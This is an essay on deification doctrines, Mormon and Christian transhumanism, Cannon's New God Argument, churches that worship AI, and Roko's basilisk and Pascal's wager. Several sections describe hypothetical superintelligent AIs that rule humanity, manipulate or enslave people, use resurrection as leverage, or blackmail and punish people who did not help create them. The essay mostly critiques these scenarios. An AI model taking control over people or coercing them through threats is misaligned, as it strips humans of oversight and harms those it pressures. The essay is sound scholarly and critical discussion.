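Theosis, or deification, is the Christian teaching that humans can come to share in God's life. The New Testament's second letter of Peter says believers may take part in the divine nature. Cannon (2022), in *Decentralization of God*, lists several early Christian writers who held this view, including Clement of Alexandria, who taught that God became human so that humans could learn how to become God. The teaching remains central in Eastern Orthodoxy, and Catholics also call it divinisation.

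Orthodox theologians hold that humans can share in God's "energies", the activity by which God is present in the world, but never in God's essence. An old comparison is to iron in a fire, which glows and burns like the fire but is still iron. On this view, a person reaches theosis by God's gift and remains a creature.

Joseph Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saint (Mormon) movement, taught that God "was once as we are now". Cannon (2008), *New God Argument Begins*, uses this saying to introduce the first assumption of its main argument. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Frequently Asked Questions*, God has a body, spirit is a kind of matter, and humans are God's children, who can grow into beings of the same kind.

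This difference largely determines whether technology could help humans become God. If God is the uncreated creator, neither humans nor an AI can become God in the full sense by improving themselves. For this reason, popes have rejected the idea that technology could make humans divine. If God is an exalted being who once lived as humans do, humans differ from God in degree, and medicine or engineering might close part of the gap.

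The Good Men Project's *If you’re a Mormon, you should be a transhumanist* sets out Cannon's argument that God wants people to use science and technology to attain godhood, which includes a glorified immortal body. Its premises are that God wants people to use the means he has ordained to take part in his work, that science and technology are among those means, and that his work is to help others attain godhood. A Latter-day Saint could accept the argument and still doubt that any particular technology, such as mind uploading, leads to godhood.

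Many Christians would object that this leaves no room for grace, God's unearned help. The association answers that grace makes human effort possible, and that people express grace by working. It accepts that resurrection is Christ's gift, and adds that people can help give it, as Latter-day Saints already do when they perform temple rites for the dead. This answer is more convincing to a Latter-day Saint than to an Orthodox or Catholic Christian, who can agree that healing the sick is God's work without thinking it could turn anybody into a god.

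The Christian Transhumanist Association, which Cannon helped to found in the 2010s, has to work with the more common doctrine. Its members see medicine and other technology as part of a Christian calling to resist illness and death and to renew creation. The association's *A Christian Transhumanist Confession* recommends examining ethical dilemmas by their effect on a person's character, by duties and by consequences. The association hopes for healing more than for engineering a God. Some Christian critics still see in this an attempt to escape dependence on God. Cannon (2026), in *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism*, concedes that this desire is common among transhumanists but denies that it defines them.

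The Mormon Transhumanist Association is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, though most of its members come from a Mormon background. All members agree to support its *Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation* (2006), which calls science and technology "among the means ordained of God" for transfiguration, immortality, resurrection and the creation of worlds. The affirmation also tells members to "become compassionate creators", and meetings often open with a reading of it.

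The Mormon Transhumanist Association held monthly meetups through the first half of 2026 and a conference, *Signs and Wonders*, in April, according to its *New Frontiers* (2026). It has outlasted its largest secular counterpart, the international organisation Humanity+. The association's *Transhumanism* page reports that Humanity+ dissolved after its membership declined. Creeds and regular meetings may have helped the Mormon group last, though this is a guess from two cases.

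### The New God Argument

Cannon and two colleagues first presented the New God Argument in Salt Lake City in August 2008, and he has revised it many times since. In *New God Argument Version 4.0*, Cannon (2026) says the argument is meant to show that anyone who trusts in humanity's superhuman future should also trust in something that may qualify as God. He says it doesn't prove that God exists. The current version is as follows.

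1. Human civilisation probably will not go extinct before it becomes superhuman. Cannon calls this the Courage Assumption, and earlier called it the Faith Assumption.
2. At least one of three things is true. Humanity will probably go extinct first, or its superhuman successor will probably centralise power, or superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are.
3. Our superhuman successor will probably decentralise power.
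4. Superhuman civilisations would therefore probably be more compassionate than we are.
5. At least one of three other things is true. Humanity will probably go extinct first, or its successor will probably not create many worlds that emulate its own evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilisation probably created our world.
6. Our successor will probably create many such worlds.
7. A superhuman civilisation therefore probably created our world.

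The fourth and seventh statements together describe a compassionate creator, which Cannon calls God. Each half of the argument lists three possibilities and rules out two.

The creation half generalises Bostrom's simulation argument. Suppose one original history leads to a civilisation that creates a thousand detailed copies of that history, each with conscious people inside. The people in all 1,001 histories have similar experiences, so someone who can't tell which history they are in should put the chance of being in the original at 1 in 1,001. This works only if computers or some other technology can produce conscious people, which nobody has shown.

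Cannon's defence of his first assumption supports only part of his argument. He says we may have moral reasons to trust that humanity will survive, and to help make it true. That makes sense for the future, because confident people may act in ways that improve their chances. But our trust has no effect on whether somebody created our world long ago. To support that claim, Cannon needs evidence that civilisations like ours usually survive and create worlds.

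*Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (Wójtowicz, 2025) gives the fullest scholarly critique of Cannon's argument, though it addresses a slightly earlier version. Wójtowicz finds the logic valid only if "probably" always means more than 50%. He cites a survey in which people's readings of the word ranged from 45% to 85%. At 45%, a statement and its opposite could both be "probable". In *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, Cannon (2025) accepts the 50% threshold and sees no problem with it.

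A remaining problem is that uncertainty grows with each step of the argument. If there were a 60% chance that a superhuman civilisation would decentralise power, and an 80% chance that a decentralised one would be more compassionate than we are, each step would be probable, but the chance of reaching compassion by this route would be only 48%. Cannon needs both probabilities to be fairly high, or some reason to think that a centralised civilisation would be compassionate too.

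Wójtowicz also sees a contradiction in making superhumanity both humanity's descendant and its creator. Cannon replies that these are different generations, just as one person can be a child and a parent. This resolves the contradiction, but a line of creators either goes back for ever or begins with a civilisation that nobody created, and our creator could come anywhere in it. Cannon's God therefore need not be the uncreated source of everything, and is closer to Tuggy's description of a deity than to the God of most philosophers.

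The argument depends most on the link between decentralised power and compassion. Without that link, the argument might still support the existence of a creator, but it would give no reason to think the creator is good. Cannon argues that technology puts growing destructive power into many hands. A civilisation in which many parties can destroy one another survives only if they cooperate very closely, and he thinks cooperation on this scale would be practically indistinguishable from compassion.

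Wójtowicz calls the reasoning "hardly convincing" and raises the main objection by asking toward whom superhumans would be compassionate. Parties that can destroy one another have a reason to treat one another well, but that reason doesn't apply to anyone harmless. Nuclear-armed states have mostly avoided fighting each other directly, but they have not been reliably gentle with weak countries. Superhumans could live in peace with one another and still treat humans the way humans treat chickens.

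Cannon answered something like this objection in an early version of the argument, reasoning that a civilisation that creates worlds should suspect that it lives in a created world itself. It would want its own creators to be kind, so it would be kind to the beings it creates. This reply would persuade someone who already believes in the golden rule, but it gives a selfish civilisation little reason to change, because its creators, if they exist, will do as they like whatever it does. In *Compassion Argument*, Cannon also disputes Bostrom's claim that almost any intelligence can have almost any goal, and proposes that intelligence places some limits on goals. To answer the objection, those limits would have to rule out indifference to weaker beings, which is a much stronger claim.

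The argument's two halves also conflict. If a superhuman civilisation created our world by copying evolutionary history, it copied smallpox and famine too. The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce doubts for similar reasons that such creators would be benevolent. Mormon theology offers a partial answer, that free beings can grow only where things can go badly wrong, but it is hard to see how this benefits an infant with smallpox.

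### What these hopes imply about a ruling AI

Cannon recognises that the New God Argument's conclusion does not cover a ruling AI. Version 4.0 lists rule by a "singleton", a single power at the top, as one way the path to compassion can fail. Cannon (2015), *New God Argument Version 3.2*, had already added the word "decentralized" to the claim about destructive power, which allows that a single power could grow enormously without needing to become kinder. Cannon (2024), *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, calls centralised powers "the greatest threat to the future of humanity" and warns that a superintelligent AI would use what it knew to manipulate and enslave people. He sees blockchains, shared records that no single party controls, as a defence.

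Critics reply that removing central power can produce tribal warfare. Cannon (2021), in *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*, answers that tribes only fragment power, because each tribe can still be a small tyranny, whereas real decentralisation spreads power throughout a system by design. In his view such a system can start without a central authority, but it would still need some way to stop a party, which could well be a superintelligence, that grew strong enough to ignore the design.

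Cannon also objects on religious grounds to rule by one being. He holds that the only God worth worshipping is one that raises others to its own level, and he points out that the great enemy in the New Testament sits alone on God's throne. He compares a good superintelligence to Christ and an evil one to Satan, so he allows that a machine could have godlike power, but he denies that power by itself deserves worship.

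In the Mormon story of a Council in Heaven before the world began, Satan proposes to force everyone to comply, which would guarantee the outcome but take away their freedom to choose. God rejects the plan. An AI that kept everyone alive, fed and housed by making every important decision would be doing something very similar. The Mormon Transhumanist Association instead uses the story to argue that people should mentor AI systems toward goodness and rely less on controlling them. That advice could backfire, because an AI that humans had mentored badly and no longer controlled would be more likely to end up ruling them.

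A harder case is an AI that rules kindly and gives people much of what they hoped for, perhaps by curing ageing, enhancing minds and bringing back the dead, but keeps the final say for itself. In a recent essay summarised by the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Cannon considers an empathetic singleton and still judges centralised power too risky. Members of other groups might be tempted. For Terasem, death would at last be optional. Prisco's followers might see their families again, and could take the AI for one of the cosmic engineers they expect.

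The power to resurrect people would also give such an AI a hold over them that no human government has had. In *Reflections on the Truths of Terasem* (2025), a contributor to Terasem's journal notes that mainstream religions leave decisions about life and death to God, and asks who should decide whether to revive somebody, and how. A ruling AI would make that decision itself. A widow who wanted her husband back would have good reason to please it, whether or not she revered it.

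Believers in theosis would be disappointed by even a generous AI ruler if its subjects never progressed toward godhood themselves. In *Theophanies of the Future*, Cannon (2025) writes that we might revere a superintelligence as God "perhaps obstructively, damningly". Latter-day Saints often understand damnation as being stopped from progressing, so people content to adore a ruling AI forever would be damned in that sense, however comfortable it made them.

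## Churches founded to worship AI

A few founders have proposed churches for worshipping AI, which none of the transhumanist groups asks its members to do. Anthony Levandowski's Way of the Future is the oldest and by far the most famous, though it existed mostly as a legal entity. Theta Noir holds rituals but calls itself an art project. Robotheism is a loose set of online groups that disagree about what the name means.

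### Levandowski's plan

Levandowski helped start Google's self-driving car programme in 2009 and received more than $120 million in incentive payments from the company, according to The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2015, while still working at Google, he filed papers in California for a nonprofit religious corporation, Dezeen reports. Its stated mission was "to develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by understanding and worshipping that Godhead. Few people outside his circle knew about the church until *Wired* found the papers in September 2017.

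The church's god did not exist yet. Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that it would come, but "not next week or next year", according to Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church*. He preferred the word "Transition" to "singularity". The Croatian newspaper 24sata's *Želite li biti kućni ljubimac ili stoka?* explains the Transition as a peaceful handover of control of the planet from humans to a superior intelligence.

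Levandowski expected an AI to rule and to decide for itself how to evolve, leaving humans to decide only how to behave around it. He hoped it would see them as its "beloved elders" and let them keep their rights. He also asked whether people would rather be its pets or its livestock, so the worship he had in mind sounds partly like a precaution.

He planned a gospel called The Manual, public ceremonies and probably a building. But the church never had a location, rituals or gatherings, according to Futurism's *True Believer*, and there is no sign that he ever published The Manual. He did get publicity, which may have been what he mainly wanted. "The idea needs to spread before the technology," he told *Wired*, as quoted by EnterpriseAM, and "The church is how we spread the word." He also meant to fund research into benevolent AI, so an advocacy group could have done much of the church's work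 just as well. The church's website later stopped mentioning "god", according to HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision*.

Some people doubted that Anthony Levandowski was serious about his church, Way of the Future. Google's self-driving division sued Uber, his new employer, in February 2017, alleging that he had taken 14,000 confidential files with him. On 16 May, Uber threatened to fire him if he did not cooperate. The next day he drafted bylaws that kept him at the head of the church until he resigned or died. Josh Crandall, a market analyst, suggested in TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* that the church might be a tactic to complicate the lawsuit.

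Levandowski had incorporated the church seventeen months before the lawsuit, so the suit cannot explain why he founded it, though it could explain why he resumed the project that May. Uber had already fired him that month (Hackett, 2017, *The Self-Driving Car Engineer Uber Fired After Google Sued Worships AI—Literally*), so the publicity came too late to save his job. Levandowski insisted that the church was neither a joke nor a marketing trick. Webb Keane told The Revealer that only Levandowski could say whether he was sincere, and that a public figure can start out sincere and become manipulative, or the reverse.

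### Tax status and money

Reports conflict about the church's tax status. In September 2017, The Drive's *Turns Out Former Uber/Waymo Engineer Anthony Levandowski Founded His Own Church* reported that Levandowski had not asked for tax exemption, but The Revealer reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) granted it. Tax data compiled by Siviq support The Revealer. An accountant signed the church's first return on 30 October 2017, a month after The Drive's report, and filed it under section 501(c)(3), the category for tax-exempt charities and religious bodies. Either the exemption came after The Drive's report or its reporter could not yet see the paperwork.

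Way of the Future's tax returns suggest that for tax purposes it was a small foundation with a religious aim, although Epstein writes that Levandowski filed everything needed to register as a church with the IRS. The IRS does not require filings from groups it designates as churches, according to ProPublica's *Word Of Truth Fellowship Inc*, which concerns an unrelated group. Other religious organisations generally have to apply for exemption unless they normally receive $5,000 a year or less, according to Tax Notes. Way of the Future did file returns, and it used the form for private foundations.

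A federal tax exemption is poor evidence that anyone is worshipping, although the IRS does sometimes check. In the IRS's *Determination Letter 202514006* (2025), which concerns a church that had stopped functioning as one, examiners looked for regular services, religious instruction, a steady congregation, ordained ministers and some form of church government. Way of the Future had bylaws and a "Dean", as Levandowski called himself, but none of the other features.

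The church's first tax return covered 2015 and recorded no money and no activities. It listed three unpaid officers, who supposedly worked a combined eleven hours a week for the church. One of them, Uber executive Lior Ron, had told *Forbes* earlier that month that he had not known about his role in the church.

The church had $175,172 at the end of 2017 and the same amount two years later. In 2019 it took in one dollar and spent nothing. Even a very small congregation that met regularly would have had some expenses, such as renting a room. Nobody has publicly identified the donor, though Levandowski could easily have given the money himself.

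He began to close the church in June 2020, and it dissolved at the end of that year, according to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes. He gave the money to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation. He said that the Black Lives Matter protests had inspired him, but that he had been thinking of closing the church long before.

The tax data only partly fit this account. They show the assets falling to zero in 2020, but only $33,674 in expenses. The accountant may have recorded the gift as a final distribution of assets instead of an expense. Or winding up may have cost $33,674 and left about $141,500 for the NAACP fund, in which case the usual figure for the gift is too high.

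Some accounts also get the order of events wrong. The church had already dissolved by 20 January 2021, when Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski, who had pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and was facing eighteen months in prison. The news came out in February, when Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* and others picked up TechCrunch's report. Lynn, in *They Are Building a Church for an AI God*, mistakenly writes that the church vanished weeks after the pardon.

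### The relaunch

In November 2023 Levandowski told a Bloomberg podcast that Way of the Future was back. According to Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*, he said that "a couple thousand people" had come together to build a spiritual connection with AI. He presented the church as a way for ordinary people, such as those in rural America, to understand AI and influence how companies build it. Keane compared this to missionaries' promises to do good to people living in darkness.

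The only reported rite took place on Reddit, where a group named after the church posted a weekly prayer. The prayer for 9 October 2024 came from the Infinite Backrooms, an archive of conversations between AI models. Its speaker is an "emergent intelligence" that wants to become more than the sum of its parts. Levandowski may have nothing to do with the group. When The Revealer's reporter asked its moderator for an interview, the moderator replied that "it tells me not to speak to the press", and said that "it" was not a press team. The moderator may have been joking or obeying a chatbot.

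Levandowski's press team also refused an interview, and he had not mentioned the church on his X account. Since then he has given no public sign of running it. Siviq's records for the original organisation end in 2020, and no service, accounts or named member from 2025 or 2026 is known. Lynn writes that the church is "not as dead" as reports of its closure in 2021 suggested, but the 2023 relaunch alone would make that true, even if the church is no longer active.

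### Theta Noir

Theta Noir began in 2020 as a collaboration on an album. Its members later made symbols, videos, poems, movements and live rituals for MENA, the superintelligence whose "great upgrade" they await. In 2023 they turned the story into an alternate reality game that players follow across websites and other media. Its operating manual contains encrypted messages for players to decipher.

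Its members use the name MENA for two rather different gods. They expect MENA to be a benevolent, all-powerful ruler who will end inequality, but they also describe it as a life form that embodies everything, living and non-living. The first would be a ruling AI that could arrive on a particular day, after engineers had built it, whereas something that already embodies everything has no need to arrive. The second is closer to the cosmic mind that some chatbot users think they have reached.

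The group calls its work "a performance art project" that creates "speculative counter-myths" about AI on its website. Singler nevertheless classifies the group as a new religious movement. A 2023 *Vice* article described it as a mixture of art project, business taking advantage of excitement about AI, and New Age cult, and reported that the group was seeking donors from big technology companies.

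If Theta Noir's members mean it when they call their work art on the website, then their rituals to MENA are performances rather than worship, and the group is not a church. They might be calling it art to avoid ridicule, but the group's history suggests they mean it, since they started with music and moved on to a game. Some people in the audience may be more devout than the performers, but there seems to be no survey of participants.

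### Robotheism

Robotheism's founder uses the name Artie Fishel, a pun on "artificial". Fishel teaches that AI is the ground of reality, that all events are determined, and that superintelligence will give people eternal life.

The first of these teachings avoids the objection that an AI cannot be God because engineers made it. A Robotheist can reply that the AI beneath the universe came first and that the ones in data centres are late expressions of it. However, this means that the impressive abilities of chatbots do not support the doctrine, since they are evidence only of what companies can build. Determinism does not support the promise of eternal life either. If everything is fixed, a future in which superintelligence ignores the dead could be just as fixed as one in which it revives them. Determinism need not stop anybody from praying, though. Calvinists believe that God has already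 decided who will be saved, and they have prayed for centuries.

Several other groups use the name or share the general idea. Wiener Zeitung's *Robotheismus* reports that most of them live on donations. The Church of Robotheism's creed borrows heavily from the Nicene Creed, the statement of faith that most Christian churches share. It describes an "Eternal Code", through which everything came to be, as "begotten, not made", the words the Nicene Creed uses for Christ. Believers await a final upload into the cloud, which they call the Second Heaven, where they expect to merge with AI and live for ever in digital form.

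The main practice is talking to chatbots, which believers use to reflect on their thoughts and so leave something of themselves in the AI. In the church's YouTube videos, lifelike AI avatars look into the camera and say they are real and have feelings. According to *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion piece in the Montreal student newspaper The Link, followers call themselves "spark bearers", a title they got from their chatbots, and believe they have awakened a sleeping god.

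The Church of AI, which describes itself as a "cybernetic collective", wants to build an AI agent that will support, maintain and eventually control the collective. It gathers as much data as it can from its members without needing to know who they are. Way of the Future, by contrast, hoped to be treated well by an AI it considered inevitable. If people joined the Church of AI in large numbers, researchers could learn something about who volunteers to be ruled by an AI and how they feel about it afterwards.

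The Christian Robotheism Church, by contrast, does not worship AI. Michael Chen, a former robotics engineer, founded it in 2018 and presents robots as tools for serving God, like the boats and fishing nets Jesus used. According to its website, the church builds robots to help its older members and combines services with robot demonstrations. An ordinary Christian could approve of all this, so an estimate of AI worshippers that counted every "Robotheist" group would include some Christians by mistake.

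### Claimed and demonstrated members

Levandowski's figure of a "couple thousand" members is the largest any of these churches has given, and he is its only source. Business Insider repeated it from Bloomberg. By 12 December 2023, Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a record of events in contemporary religion on a Baylor University website, had repeated it from another website, TS2. A reader who sees the number in three or four places could easily think that several people had checked it.

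The Revealer's reporter looked for these two thousand people and found the Reddit group, which had 342 members. Membership doesn't show belief, since joining takes one click and the reporter had joined to research the story. In 2017, TechNewsWorld reported that the church consisted of "just its Dean".

Claudia Paganini, a philosopher at the University of Innsbruck who has written a book about AI as the new god, told Wiener Zeitung that the number of Robotheists is growing rapidly, but the article gives no figure. She bases her case partly on how willing people are to credit AI with divine attributes such as omniscience. She may be right about that, but people can call a chatbot all-knowing without being Robotheists. Theta Noir does not appear to claim a specific number of members.

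The public evidence therefore suggests that a few hundred people follow these groups online. It does not show that many of them worship regularly, apart from whoever was reading the prayers on Reddit. There may well be private groups that no journalist has found, since people have good reason to hide a belief that others would laugh at. But if churches that want publicity had thousands of members, there should be more evidence of them.

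Large numbers and headlines are also unreliable evidence of AI worship outside these churches. In early 2026, AI agents appeared to found a religion, Crustafarianism, on Moltbook, a social network where humans may only watch. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the site had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. That number reflects how easily software can open accounts, and none of the agents is a person who reveres an AI.

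Tangermann (2026), in *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God*, repeats a rumour that some engineers at the AI company Anthropic "worship" its model Claude. The rumour comes from a columnist for *The Spectator*, who qualified it with "if true". Nobody has named a worshipper or described an act of worship, so the rumour should not yet count as evidence that the people who build AI revere it.

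### Why publicity has outrun practice

A church that worships AI is easy to found on paper and attractive to the press. Levandowski needed only a few forms and the names of two other people. Journalists could then write about a famous engineer, a lawsuit and an AI god without having to find a congregation. Most later reports relied on the same filings and the same *Wired* interview, so coverage grew even though the church was inactive.

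Chatbots have since made it easy to look like a busy church as well. A group used to need people to write its sermons, paint its symbols and appear in its films, but one person can now make all of these in an afternoon. A website full of scripture, which used to be weak evidence of a community, is now hardly evidence at all. The Link's writer complains that Robotheism spreads through this kind of mass-produced material.

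A god who has not arrived gives its followers little to do. Christians and Jews have waited many centuries for a Messiah, but they have had commandments, feast days and prayers to occupy them. Way of the Future never offered an equivalent. The people who most want guidance from an AI can get it from an app without joining a church. Shipley observes that chatbots are beginning to take on roles that once belonged to spiritual advisers and religious communities. They therefore compete with an AI church as much as with any other.

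### What lasting religions have

Religions that survive their founders usually have regular gatherings, which give members friends they would lose by leaving. The Mormon Transhumanist Association has held many more such gatherings than any of the AI churches.

Lasting religions also tend to ask a lot of their members. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious communes lasted longer when they imposed stricter demands, such as giving up alcohol or property. One explanation is that demands keep out people who want the benefits without contributing, so those who remain can trust one another. Such demands also make devotion hard to fake. By contrast, people can join an AI church's online group with little commitment. Strict rules are not enough, however, if no children grow up in the faith. The Shakers were among the most demanding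 communities in America, but they were celibate, and only a handful remain.

Most of these groups are less than ten years old, so it would be unfair to fault them for lacking a second generation. Brian Wilson, a historian of American religion, told TechNewsWorld in 2017 that "new religions have started with less" than Way of the Future had. He thought the real test comes when a charismatic leader dies. Way of the Future faced an easier version of this test in 2020, when its leader lost interest, and no member is known to have objected or tried to keep the church going.

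Buck wrote in *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past* that the church might have been preparing the way for future religion, or might have been the first sign that AI worship would fail. Its closure does not settle which. Levandowski closed the church two years before ChatGPT appeared, when hardly anyone had talked with an AI that seemed wise, and he never held a service. The failure shows that a famous founder and worldwide headlines were not enough to create a congregation, but it is weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI that was already running their lives.

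## Worship as protection against a powerful future AI

In *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2017) reports that Levandowski expected a superintelligence to look after the planet better than humans do and to favour the people who had helped it to power. "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" Levandowski asked him. People give their pets food, grooming, medical care and entertainment, he said, and he did not want to find out how a superintelligence would treat an animal that bit, barked and annoyed it. The blog Afflictor, which reprints part of the interview, summarises the offer as praying now in order to be accepted as pets later.

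### What the pet argument can support

The comparison with animals is weaker than it sounds, because humans generally choose which animals to keep for company and which to raise for meat by species, not behavior. A friendly pig usually still goes to the slaughterhouse. An AI that wanted something from humans might likewise take it from both its admirers and its enemies. Levandowski himself warned Harris against pushing the analogy too far.

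A better argument than the comparison with animals is that human rulers often reward people who backed them early. But they do this largely because they will need backing again, and a superintelligence with decisive power would not. It would reward early supporters only if gratitude were among its goals. It might get something like gratitude from its builders or from human writing, but then it would probably also pick up the common human view that it is wrong to mistreat people for failing to flatter you.

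Even a grateful AI would have more reason to thank engineers and investors than worshippers, whose prayers would not have helped build it. Levandowski's answer was that people were "raising a god" and should think about how to do it well, as the parents of a gifted child would. Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) quotes the remark and objects that his followers would be making a god with their own hands and then trying to placate it. If early treatment does shape an AI's character, that is a good reason to train it carefully, but not necessarily to worship it.

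### Roko's basilisk

A more frightening version of the argument starts from the threat of punishment rather than Levandowski's hope of favours. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted it on LessWrong, a blog about reasoning and AI founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it was supposed to put a person in danger.

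Roko imagined a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people understood more and had thought longer about their values. Such an AI would want to have existed sooner, because more than 150,000 people die every day and it might have saved them. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would make them give more, and the AI would arrive earlier. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes him admitting that this "would be unjust", though he thought a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, would accept exactly this sort of injustice.

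Roko used decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, to explain how an AI could threaten people before it existed. The argument drew on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by its effects, therefore recommends defecting.

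If the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so cooperating brings $10 and defecting brings $1. Under Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory," the copies should cooperate. This holds even if one copy plays years after the other, because the choices match without either causing the other.

LessWrong's page presents this as a threat from Bob to Alice. Bob does not exist yet, but his program will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. If Alice knows his program exactly and is certain that he will exist one day, she has a reason to pay. The threat works only because she can predict him accurately. Roko's AI would single out people who know about it for the same reason. Someone who never thought of the AI could not have responded to its threat, so punishing that person would serve no purpose.

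Many of the targets would be dead by the time the AI existed, so it would have to punish simulations of them, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a sceptics' site long critical of LessWrong. The threat therefore frightens only people who regard a simulated copy as themselves. The AI would also have to recover much of the same lost information that Tipler's proposed resurrection requires.

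Roko was arguing against building this kind of AI, as Bensinger (2015) points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, but journalists often present him as urging people to serve it. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Bensinger adds that the sites that describe the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it to raise funds.

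Roko also suggested a cheap way out for worried donors, who could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating any winnings. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor would win and donate the money.

### Why the AI would gain nothing by punishing

Once the AI existed, nothing it did could change when it was created. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk in a 2014 Reddit reply, because torturing people would use up resources and achieve nothing. Human courts punish past acts partly to deter future offenders, but nobody could fail to create an AI that already existed, so the AI would have no future offenders to deter.

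This might not satisfy someone who accepts timeless decision theory, which allows an agent to keep a promise or carry out a threat that no longer benefits it. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and gave in, and it then punished nobody. Alice should give in only if she can tell whether Bob will follow through or is bluffing. She could tell by reading his program, but no human can read the program of a superintelligence that nobody has built. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

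People can also refuse to give in. An AI that could predict them well enough to blackmail them could also predict their refusal, so it would gain nothing by threatening them. Yudkowsky illustrates the general policy with a bargaining game in which two people get $10 only if they agree how to split it. If the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings in slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so the other player does no better than by asking for a fair half. According to LessWrong's page, nobody has formally solved the problem of designing a blackmail-proof decision theory, so this is a strong argument rather than a proof.

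Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) objects to an earlier step in the basilisk argument, the assumption that the AI is inevitable, because people could refuse to build it. Obeying the basilisk would make it more likely to exist, whereas buying fire insurance doesn't normally make a fire more likely. This is a good objection to Roko's AI, which nobody would have a reason to build except fear of it. It is weaker against Levandowski, because companies are trying to build superintelligence for other reasons, and one person's refusal to worship it will not stop them.

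### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God even if the evidence is uncertain, because a mistaken believer loses little and a mistaken unbeliever loses everything. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* calls the wager "a kind of eternal insurance policy". *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2018) treats the AI version, Roko's Basilisk, as implicit religion, a commitment that takes a religious form among people who may not think of themselves as religious.

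Philosophers usually answer Pascal by pointing out that there are other possible gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The same goes for AIs. Let p be the chance of an AI that punishes people who were not devoted to it, and L the loss that a devotee would avoid. Let q be the chance of an AI that punishes flatterers, M the loss it would inflict on them, and c the cost of devotion. Devotion pays if

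p·L − q·M − c > 0.

Suppose devotion is as bad as losing 5 days of ordinary life, punishment is as bad as losing 10,000 days (about 27 years), and the chance of an AI that punishes people who don't worship it is 0.001. If no AI punishes flatterers, devotion has an expected gain of 0.001 × 10,000 − 5 = 5 days. But if an AI that punishes flatterers is equally likely and equally harsh, the expected result is 10 − 10 − 5 = −5 days.

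Raising p and q equally doesn't make devotion worthwhile. According to *Roko's Basilisk* (Felton, 2025), Roko once put the probability of harm at something like 1 in 500. With p and q both at 0.002, the two threats cancel again and the devotee is still 5 days worse off. At the original p of 0.001, devotion is worthwhile only if q is below 0.0005, so the devotee needs grounds for thinking the first AI more than twice as likely as the second. Roko's AI demanded all of a donor's disposable income, and if that were as bad as losing 100 days, devotion would not be worthwhile even with q at zero.

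An AI that already exists has little use for punishing either people who failed to help it or people who flattered it, so both punishments are very unlikely, and we have almost no evidence about their relative probability. A defender could reply that the first is more likely, because almost any AI would benefit from having helpers and few would have any use for punishing flattery, but this is a fair point only about rewards offered in advance. The philosopher William James thought that a god would probably take pleasure in refusing people who believed for Pascal's reasons. An AI built to value honesty might react the same way, and one built to protect humanity might also blame people who had rushed its creation to save themselves. Yudkowsky noted in 2010 that an opposing AI was as easy to imagine as Roko's, and according to RationalWiki, Roko himself made the "many gods" objection to his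 own argument in 2020.

### Why infinite stakes do not help

Pascal treated the stakes as infinite because heaven lasts forever. Any chance above zero of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, which outweighs any finite burden of devotion. But a god who punishes flatterers could also threaten an infinite loss. The expected value of devotion is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Showing that Pascal's God is a million times more likely does not help, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite.

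With infinite stakes, the formula also gives worship no higher value than tossing a coin and worshipping only if it lands heads, because half of an infinite expectation is still infinite. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pressed this objection. Pascal's defenders can add a rule that when several options have infinite expected value, one should choose the option most likely to bring the infinite reward. The choice then depends on whether p is larger than q, as it mostly did when the stakes were finite.

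Unless something like Tipler's physics is correct, an AI would have limited energy and so could not inflict infinite punishment. It could still threaten an enormous one. Yudkowsky calls the resulting problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. But anyone who always gives in will end up obeying whoever makes the largest threat, and any mugger can make a huge one.

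### How many people it has frightened

Some people were distressed. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had been having "terrible nightmares" about punishment by a future AI. (Felton misattributes this sentence to Yudkowsky, who was quoting Roko.) Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject. In his deletion notice he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko later said he wished he had never come across the ideas that led to the post.

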